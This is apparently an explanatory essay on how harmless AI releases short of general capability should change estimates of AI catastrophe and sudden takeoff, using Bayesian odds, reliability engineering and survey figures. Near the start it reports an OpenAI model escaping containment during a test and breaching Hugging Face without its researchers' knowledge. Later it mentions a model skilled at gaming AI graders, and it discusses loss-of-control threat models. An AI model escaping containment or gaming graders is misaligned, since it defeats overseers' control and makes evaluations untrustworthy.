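# What AI Systems Short of Full Generality Tell Us About Catastrophic Risk and Sudden Takeoff

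## The question and the terms it needs

Each new generation of artificial intelligence (AI) can do things that earlier ones could not, and so far none has caused a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who study the risk disagree about how reassuring that record is. They also disagree about whether AI will keep improving step by step or could at some point leap far beyond human ability before anyone can respond.

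Much the same dispute recurs with every release. A company releases a model that can do something new, such as find security holes in widely used software, after some people had warned that systems like it could become dangerous. Customers then use the model for months, and nothing terrible happens.

"Nothing terrible" needs a qualification. Axios's *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This happened during a test, and the OpenAI researchers running it did not know, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. These were real intrusions into other people's computers, but they were very far from the end of human control.

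Some observers find the record of AI systems so far reassuring, because critics predicted harm on a scale that did not occur when the systems were released. In their view, each harmless system makes it slightly less likely that AI is the kind of technology that ends in disaster, and a long run of moderate improvements makes a sudden leap look less likely too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They group AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species.

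Other observers think the record concerns the wrong systems. Their worry has always been about AI that could outmanoeuvre people across the board, and they would expect a system that cannot do that to be harmless even in a world headed for disaster. To them, a new model matters because its added ability brings the dangerous kind of system closer. They also think smooth progress so far leaves open what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving AI.

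### The terms

A *risk estimate* is a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In conversation people often call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom" (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). But "doom" covers several outcomes. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction (the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years), loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives) and loss of control (AI systems hold political power but may leave people much private freedom). They do not count loss of control alone as existential risk. The definition of catastrophe given above counts it if it is permanent, so it will yield somewhat higher probabilities than theirs.

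*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers and users intend. A system is *goal-directed* to the extent that it chooses actions for the outcomes it expects, over many steps and despite obstacles. A program that suggests the next word of an email is hardly goal-directed. An agent is much more so if it tries a dozen ways to fix a piece of software and, when it lacks a password, looks for another way in. The two properties matter in combination, because poor alignment does limited damage in a system that pursues nothing for long, and strong goal-directedness is useful when the aims are right.

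*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A *sudden takeoff* is one too fast or too abrupt for people to notice problems and correct them. Whether a takeoff is sudden therefore depends on who has to respond, since two years might be ample for an engineering team but too short to negotiate an international treaty. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI could start to improve so fast that people would no longer understand the new systems or be able to keep them in check. The mechanism they have in mind is the automation of AI research, in which each better system speeds up work on the next.

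An AI system has *partial capability* if it does some tasks well but is weak or unreliable at others that a competent person can do. It has *general capability* if it is competent at nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones.

Cappelen and colleagues also divide the case for worry into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, which could happen in four main ways. Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban could stop progress. If neither does, very powerful systems might have goals that keep them from doing harm, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. A new model that is both impressive and well behaved therefore weakens the hope that progress will stall. It may also strengthen the hope that powerful systems will have acceptable goals, though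 this is disputed.

### How evidence moves a probability

An *update* is a change that someone makes to a probability in response to evidence. Bayes' rule fixes how large the change should be, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability of a claim with the probability of its rival, so a 10% risk estimate corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule then reads:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

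The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E as P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). Dividing this expression for one hypothesis by the same expression for its rival cancels P(E), so the ratio of their probabilities after the observation equals the ratio before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

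Suppose someone puts 10% on an eventual AI catastrophe, and researchers then examine a new model for hidden aims. If the world is headed for catastrophe, the examination has a 60% chance of coming back clean, because the danger may not show yet. If it isn't, the chance is 90%, and the other 10% are false alarms. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or 2/3, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 2:27, a probability of about 7%. If the examination found something, the ratio would be 40/10, or 4, which would move the odds to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A bad result would change the estimate more than a clean one, but it is also less likely. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two possible estimates average to exactly 10%, since otherwise the person could have updated before the examination.

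If the examination instead comes back clean 90% of the time in both worlds, the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the clean result is no evidence about catastrophe. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if its probability differs between them. Even an astonishing feat has a likelihood ratio of 1 if it had a 1% chance beforehand under both.

Much of the disagreement over harmless AI systems is about this ratio. Those who find the record reassuring think harmless systems were noticeably more likely if AI is safe than if it is not. Their opponents think systems of limited ability would have been harmless whether or not AI is safe, which puts the ratio close to 1.

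### What people currently estimate

Published figures for the old odds differ enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's newest answers on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. In September its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) added forecasts by four leading AI models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an older and much larger survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put one of that survey's questions, word for word, to 241 language models. Two small polls date from the autumn of 2026. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers,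 whose answers are summarised in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, covered in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | 2050; 2100 | median 2%; 5% |
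| Four AI models, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | the same | 2050; 2100 | median 6%; 12.3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models, 2026 (Kauk) | the same | no date | median 10% |
| 103 AI researchers, 2026 (Alliancy) | a catastrophe caused by AI | this century | over four in ten say at least 10% |
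| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, 2026 (Omni) | extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | from "low" to 60–80% |

Averages hide most of the disagreement. Among the 1,321 researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Estimates from named individuals vary as widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the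 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences in what the questions count. A world in which everyone survives but machines rule would count in the survey of researchers but not in the forecasting panel. Estimates are also much higher when the threshold is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. The study counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. The forecasting panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Many people therefore expect serious harm from AI but think a catastrophe in the strict sense is unlikely.

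The answers also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a question very similar to the one put to the researchers, and its median fell in the 40–60% band. People who attend such an event are not a random sample. By contrast, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British research programme RAI, describes a survey in which only 3% of respondents raised existential risk, although a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems.

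None of these numbers is based on data comparable to the accident statistics insurers use to set premiums. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that the figures are "not the result of a validated model or method". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, partly agrees. Harford quotes him calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The language models' agreement on 10% adds little independent evidence. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and thinks the 10% figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written.

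These are good reasons not to treat any one figure as a measurement. The odds form is still useful because it separates a person's starting probability from the strength of the evidence. Two people can agree completely about the evidence and still hold very different probabilities. In the example above, the clean examination, with its ratio of 2/3, lowers one person's probability from 50% to 40% and another's from 0.12% to 0.08%.

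Forecasters agree that faster AI progress raises the risk. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The AI models' forecasts for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when they assumed a better-than-expected score on a general index of AI ability. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters, superforecasters most of all, underestimated progress over the past 18 months, so the 10% estimate for rapid progress deserves particular attention.

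### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The best systems do far more than answer questions. They solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, including 90 of the 500 most prominent in a single release in October (thezvi, *AI #189*). They find and exploit flaws in real software, and they work as agents in coordinated groups of hundreds. They are about as good as the best people at predicting world events. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals still beat a team of the top ten AI forecasters over the summer, but by a margin well within chance. Their forecasting ability is uneven, however. Models did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) in tests about a year ago, and specialists consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought they were still behind top superforecasters.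 Models can also predict some of their own behaviour, but not dependably enough for anyone to rely on their account of what they can do. Researchers disagree about whether all this already amounts to general capability. In the Cybernews poll, which defined the idea in nearly the terms used above, 22.3% of the researchers answered that such a system exists, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

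## How much a run of harmless systems should lower an estimate

In the earlier example, an examination that found no hidden aims lowered the estimate because finding some would have raised it, but the fall can be far smaller than the rise. Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of visibly misbehaving in its first year if AI is headed for catastrophe, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Misbehaviour then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10. A year without visible misbehaviour has a 90% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so it multiplies the odds by only 0.91. A starting estimate of 10% would rise to 53% after misbehaviour and fall to 9.2% after a year without it.

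The possible new estimates must still average out to the present one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI catastrophe, calls this rule *conservation of expected evidence*. For any claim H and any observation E:

> P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The equation holds because whenever H is true, E is either true or false. In the example of the new system, the overall chance of misbehaviour is 1.9% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%). The estimate therefore has a 1.9% chance of rising by 42.6 points, which offsets its 98.1% chance of falling by 0.83 points.

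Yudkowsky takes his example of people breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches try to seem virtuous. People make the same mistake about AI if they treat a model's misbehaviour as proof of bad aims and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding them. To be consistent, anyone who counts misbehaviour as a sign of danger has to count good behaviour as some evidence of safety, though it may be very weak evidence, as in the numbers above.

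Weak evidence adds up. Ten harmless systems in a row would lower the estimate from 10% to about 4%, and 24 would roughly cancel one case of misbehaviour. This works only if each system is a new opportunity for the danger to appear. If none of the ten can do anything worse than the first, the tenth adds almost no evidence.

### Worry that one can see coming

The rule requires the average of possible future estimates, weighted by their probability, to equal the current estimate, but a change in one direction can still be more likely than a change in the other. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect tomorrow's newspaper to make them surer. The 1% chance that it will lower their confidence to zero keeps the average at 99%.

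The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this in 2023 to a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself: a new model comes out, it is better than the last one, and people become more worried, although they had expected it to be better. To show what consistency would require, he imagined someone who is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today must then be:

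> 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who thinks a scary-smart model is 80% likely to arrive, and who would raise their estimate to 50% on seeing it, should expect that rise with 80% confidence. Carlsmith worried that people would mistakenly give a much lower figure now because the future model feels abstract. They might say 20% for the scary-smart case, which makes 18% overall, and then move to 50% when they see the model. Its arrival would not be a surprise, since they thought it likely all along, but they had failed to imagine how they would judge it.

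OpenAI has since released a real GPT-6. Carlsmith made up his numbers for illustration, but anyone who had held them should now be at 50% if they find the model scary smart and 10% if they don't. He left readers to decide what "scary smart" means, but GPT-6 belongs to a generation of systems that settle open problems in mathematics and break into real software, so most people who used the phrase in 2023 would probably have to say it applies. On his numbers, their estimate would rise eight points, to 50%. Someone who agrees but hasn't become more worried may have a good reason, such as finding powerful models easier to steer than they had expected. They may also simply have got used to the model, since Carlsmith noticed that AI feats tend to look less frightening once they happen in an ordinary week. Getting used to a model is not evidence about its risk.

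The same reasoning limits the chance anyone can give to becoming much more worried. If there is a chance *q* that an estimate will grow *x*-fold, that possibility alone contributes *q* × *x* times the present estimate to the average future estimate. That average can't exceed the present estimate, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. Someone at 1% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. The limit is severe for very low and very high estimates. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Anyone who holds that estimate should be about 99% sure that they will never reach 10%, whatever new models, accidents or arguments appear. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never fall to 99%.

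Carlsmith's own estimate failed a check of this kind. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced, agentic AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply that if he saw such systems arrive, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He realised that machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him far more than these figures implied, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

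By the 1/*x* rule, he should have thought such a doubling less than 50% likely. Perhaps the evidence in between was surprising enough to justify it, but he was willing to say that the first number had been wrong. He also advised people not to stick with an old estimate out of loyalty.

Carlsmith's method assumes that a person's later, closer view is the better one. He raised a counterexample. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will feel sure of a crash once they are in the air, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk today because of that. He called the choice between the earlier and later views a judgement call. So the check can show that someone's estimates are inconsistent, but not which of them should change.

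### Warnings that have not come true yet

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who are reassured because the critics' warnings haven't come true. He describes a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

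The doctor warned that 100 mg, like each later dose, had some chance of being the deadly one, so several safe doses in a row don't contradict him. How much they weaken his warning depends on how large a chance he gave. Alexander works this out for a warning that Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon in response to new arms for Ukraine. He compares a theory that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of triggering a strike with a theory that it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds between them and then sees three deliveries without a strike multiplies the odds of the first theory by 0.98³, or about 0.94, which lowers its probability from 50% to 48.5%. At this rate, it would take about 34 deliveries without a strike to make the second theory twice as likely as the first.

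By contrast, if a forecaster had said 90%, three rounds without a disaster would multiply the odds on her theory by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. In Alexander's version, someone who trusts a 90% forecaster and a near-0% forecaster equally expects a 45% chance of disaster in the next round. After three rounds without one, that person should expect a 0.09% chance.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Each release without a catastrophe counts heavily against a forecast that it would probably cause one, and hardly at all against a forecast that put the chance at 2%. So it makes sense to check what probability an old warning gave before calling it a false alarm.

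Alexander restricts his argument to dangers that become more likely until they happen, such as poisoning as a drug's dose rises or death as an old man ages. This excludes some warnings. If someone warns before each election that the winning party will abolish democracy, there is no reason to think the chance rises each time, and people who believed her should move back towards their earlier estimate as elections pass without it happening.

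He counts AI among the growing dangers because he would be surprised if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is plausible, and AI can arguably hack important systems already. But this isn't enough to support the argument when the danger is extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A drug certainly has a deadly dose, but there may be no level of ability at which AI causes a catastrophe, because people may keep control of it at every level. A model of the problem has to allow for that.

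### Where the danger lies

Suppose that AI will pass through ten levels of capability. Catastrophe begins at one of them or never. Each level has an 8% chance of being the one, and "never" has the remaining 20%, so the total risk at the start is 80%. (The figures are high only to make the changes easy to see.)

Now AI passes five levels safely, which eliminates the 40 of the original 100 points of probability assigned to those levels. Of the remaining 60, 40 belong to levels still ahead and 20 to "never". The total risk therefore falls from 80% to 40/60, or 67%, while the risk at the very next level rises from 8% to 8/60, or 13%.

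The result depends on how the 80% was initially spread across the levels. If all of it is on levels 8 to 10, passing the first five leaves the estimate at 80%.

| Levels passed safely | Danger spread evenly: total risk | Danger spread evenly: risk at next level | Danger only at levels 8–10: total risk | Danger only at levels 8–10: risk at next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 80% | 0% |
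| 3 | 74% | 11% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 80% | 0% |
| 7 | 55% | 18% | 80% | 27% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 57% | 57% |

If all the danger had been in the first five levels, passing them would have reduced the risk to zero. The same harmless record can therefore lower an 80% estimate to 0%, lower it to 67%, or leave it unchanged.

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of a safe record is the share of the danger that lay above the level AI has now reached. If the danger was spread evenly over ten levels and AI has passed five, the ratio is one half, and the odds of danger fall from 4:1 to 2:1. People who think danger begins only when AI could seize control put nearly all of it at the highest levels, so for them the ratio stays near 1 until AI gets there. Anyone who finds the record reassuring must have thought that much of the danger lay at levels AI has already passed, and it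 is fair to ask whether they thought so beforehand.

The rise in next-level risk matters less for people with low estimates. If someone starts at 10%, spread evenly over the ten levels, their estimate drops to 5.3% after five harmless levels, while the risk at the next level rises only from 1% to 1.05%.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same mathematics in everyday settings. A letter is in a desk with 80% probability and is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. They compare this to police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner. The officers are right to grow more alert at every door even as they grow more doubtful that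 he is in the neighbourhood at all.

Most people find this hard. Of 61 students who answered a question about each of the two chances, only 12 got both directions right, and nobody got all the numbers right. In about two thirds of the answers, students assumed that one of the probabilities stays fixed. Some insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80% whatever the search turned up. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted that for every empty drawer, which makes the chance that the letter is in the desk fall too quickly.

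In arguments about AI, some people wrongly treat a long harmless record as irrelevant to the total risk, while others wrongly treat it as proof that the next system will be as safe as the last.

Falk and colleagues found that students did better when the problem was described differently. When a new group was told that the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of them solved it. In the AI model, the 20% on "never" corresponds to the locked drawers. It stays the same size while the rest shrinks, so its share of what remains grows. But no one in that group solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus.

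Real AI progress doesn't come in numbered levels as it does in the model, so people can disagree about how many levels AI has passed. The model also assumes that danger becomes apparent as soon as AI reaches the fatal level, but a system that could do great harm might not do it at once.

### When a harmless milestone raises the estimate

Passing a level safely can raise the total risk, because a new model is evidence about how soon more advanced AI will arrive as well as about safety. Carlsmith credits an illustration of this to Katja Grace. A boat is going down a river, and its passenger is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger, so the risk of death is 8%. When the boat passes the one-mile mark and there is no sign, the waterfall is certain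 and the risk rises to 10%, even though the journey so far has been calm and the passenger will most likely survive.

For AI the estimate splits in the same way, into the chance that general AI arrives by some date and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose someone puts the first at 50% and the second at 20%:

> 50% × 20% = 10%

Then a company releases a far more able model, and it does no great harm. The person now thinks general AI by that date much more likely, 80%. Because the model behaved well, they also lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%:

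> 80% × 15% = 12%

The person is right to be more worried even though the model was reassuring about safety. The second figure would have had to fall from 20% to 12.5% to leave the total unchanged. Even the fall to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which is strong evidence to get from one well-behaved system. With the ratio of 0.91 from the example of the quiet year, the second figure would fall only to 18.5%, and the total would be nearly 15%.

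Suppose someone with these figures gave the milestone an even chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, they must lower their estimate from 10% to 8%, because their estimates for the two outcomes, 12% and 8%, have to average 10%.

This upward effect is limited because the chance of arrival can't exceed 100%. If a person already puts it at 80%, further progress alone can raise their estimate of catastrophe by at most a quarter. A second harmless milestone might take the chance of arrival to 95% and the chance of catastrophe given arrival to 12%, for an overall estimate of 11.4%. After that, changes in the estimate would come mostly from good behaviour. The effect also depends on the estimate having a date. For someone who has always been certain that general AI will come eventually, and asks only whether it will ever cause a catastrophe, the first milestone would lower the estimate from 20%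 to 15%. So the same news can consistently make a person more worried about catastrophe by 2050 and less worried overall. Results from surveys that give a deadline and surveys that don't may therefore move in opposite directions after the same release.

### What engineers conclude from systems that have never failed

People who certify aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They need to know that a failure is extremely rare, but usually their only evidence is that the system hasn't failed yet.

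The simplest tool is the *rule of three*. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At the same confidence level, thirty major AI releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a chance above about 10% per release. They would be compatible with a 2% chance, as Alexander's arithmetic also suggests.

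Self-driving cars show how much safe operation such evidence can require. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the standard calculation that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it is as safe as those drivers. If engineers are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that, 69 million miles are enough.

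An older analysis turned the question round and asked how long a clean record is likely to last. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for a time *t*₀ without failing should give it this chance of lasting a further time *t*:

> *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

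A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. To give it even odds of running for another billion hours, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

Applying the formula to AI mostly shows how little we can conclude from the record alone. ChatGPT is four years old, and four years without a catastrophe would give a 14% chance of lasting through 2050 without one. If we count from 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, seventy years without a catastrophe give 74%. Neither number is a sensible forecast, because the formula assumes that the rate of failure is constant and that we know nothing else. The numbers differ so much only because they use different starting dates, and the record gives no basis for choosing between them.

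Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to aviation's reliability standard. Testing for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

AI companies can run enormous numbers of copies of a model at once, which exposes common faults within days but helps much less in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. For that purpose, a year with a million copies running is closer to one trial than to a million, because the copies share the same flaws and a catastrophe might depend on what many of them do together or on how much power people have handed over to them.

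If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, further clean results can eventually lower their confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, a 2022 paper, considers an assessor who has such doubts and wants the most cautious conclusion their beliefs allow. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero, because a very long unbroken run is also what one would see if the tests kept repeating each other.

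AI systems also change from one release to the next. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, note that the usual statistical methods treat any change to a system or its surroundings as invalidating the earlier record, and they look for conditions under which that record can still count. The main one is that the new version is probably no less safe than the old one, however safe the old one was, as when an independent safety monitor is added to the same system. The old record then supports the new version, up to a ceiling. If engineers are 95% sure that the change did not make the system less safe, even an endless clean record of the old version gives them, on the most cautious reading, only 95% confidence in the new one before it has run.

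A more capable AI model fits this condition badly, because its makers may have added safeguards but have also added the new abilities that people worry about. Suppose engineers make only the weaker assumption that systems of the new type are usually at least as safe as systems of the old type. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that more failure-free experience with the old system can then eventually lower confidence in the new one. This happens because evidence that the old system is exceptionally safe raises the probability of the cases in which the new one is worse.

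Engineers often build trust in a product by changing it a little at a time and checking that each version works. This helps, but less than one would hope. It can fail even for machinery, Littlewood and Strigini note, because reinforcing one part may shift the strain to another that can't take it. Some large programs reach a point where a fix is as likely to make things worse as better. Littlewood and Strigini also consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* attempts so far. An observer who knows nothing else should put the next attempt's chance of success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten harmless generations of AI, that would be 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure, and the formula applies only if the eleventh generation is the same kind of system as the first ten. They write that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

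These arguments do not set a permanent limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever proposed one. By then, faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, and the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up could be trusted. That doubt seems at least as serious for AI models, which may behave differently in a test than in use.

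In practice, engineers release systems in stages. Bishop and colleagues calculate how long a new system may run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Each accident-free period extends the permitted time. A fast-growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner, so the permitted time in months or years grows more slowly than the permitted mileage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach as a way to contain risk early while evidence builds. AI companies also release in stages, but their models gain abilities as well as users between stages, so a stage without accidents justifies less expansion than it would for a car.

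People's confidence after a run of harmless systems depends heavily on their confidence before it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this point about cars and adds that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. Prior confidence in a car comes from known physics, tested parts and a century of traffic statistics, but there is little comparable evidence about AI catastrophe.

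### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

A more radical doubt about the record starts from the fact that nobody can observe human extinction. Everyone who looks back will find a past without it, whether the risk was small or large, so, the argument goes, such a past is no evidence that the risk was small. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the *anthropic shadow*. They argued that disasters that would have wiped out observers are missing from the record however frequent they are, so estimates based on the record come out too low.

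The claim is that, given that someone is there to ask, survival has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so survival never changes the odds.

The reply is that survival counts as evidence if it was likelier beforehand under one theory than another. Someone in 2022 could have compared two theories, one with a 2% chance of extinction at each major release and one with none, and worked out how likely humanity was to reach 2026 under each. Survival was a little likelier under the second, so reaching 2026 is some evidence for it, even though extinction would have left nobody to observe it. A prisoner who survives because fifty expert marksmen all miss would surely conclude that they missed on purpose, even though he could never have observed a hit. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, among others, has argued on similar lines that the anthropic shadow creates no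 bias.

The reply is convincing for a single group of people who follow their own history forward. But philosophers don't agree on how a person should reason when they don't know which of many possible worlds they are in, or on whether worlds with more survivors deserve more weight.

The dispute changes very little for AI. The shadow could hide only outcomes that leave no observers, and a permanent loss of human control would leave many. It also wouldn't hide smaller disasters. If AI regularly came close to catastrophe, we would expect accidents that killed thousands, or systems that people regained control of only with great difficulty, and the survivors would know about them. Even for extinction, the dispute makes little difference while the chance per release is small. After three releases, a person who counts survival as evidence lowers their probability for the 2% theory from 50% to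 48.5%, while a person who doesn't stays at 50%.

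## What separates partial from general capability

The harmless systems of the past are a good guide to later ones only if the two are alike. People who discount the record usually do so because no system so far has been general. "General" covers at least three properties, which existing systems combine in very different ways. *Breadth* is the range of tasks a system can do. *Reliability* is how consistently it does them, especially when they are long or unlike anything in its training. *Goal-directedness*, as already defined, is separate from both.

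AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has almost no breadth because it plays only one board game. It plays that game extremely well and is goal-directed, choosing each move for its effect on the chance of winning, over a couple of hundred moves, against an opponent trying to stop it. Nobody fears AlphaGo, because its goals don't reach beyond the board.

ChatGPT in 2023 was close to the opposite. It was broad enough to explain a tax form, write a sonnet and repair a short program, but it often got things wrong. It also had hardly any goals, and it stopped once it had answered.

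An agent that runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can handle many kinds of tasks and pursue goals over many steps, but its reliability is uneven. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward.

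Reliability matters more on longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish the hundred-step task about 90% of the time. So a small improvement on each step can turn an agent that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can often fix their mistakes, so their success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The evaluator METR uses a common measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can finish about half the time.

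### How researchers grade generality

AI with general capability is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier attempts to define it, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and proposes a grid that grades systems by breadth and by how well they perform compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The grade depends only on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, whether it has a body or whether anyone has put it to use.

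| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
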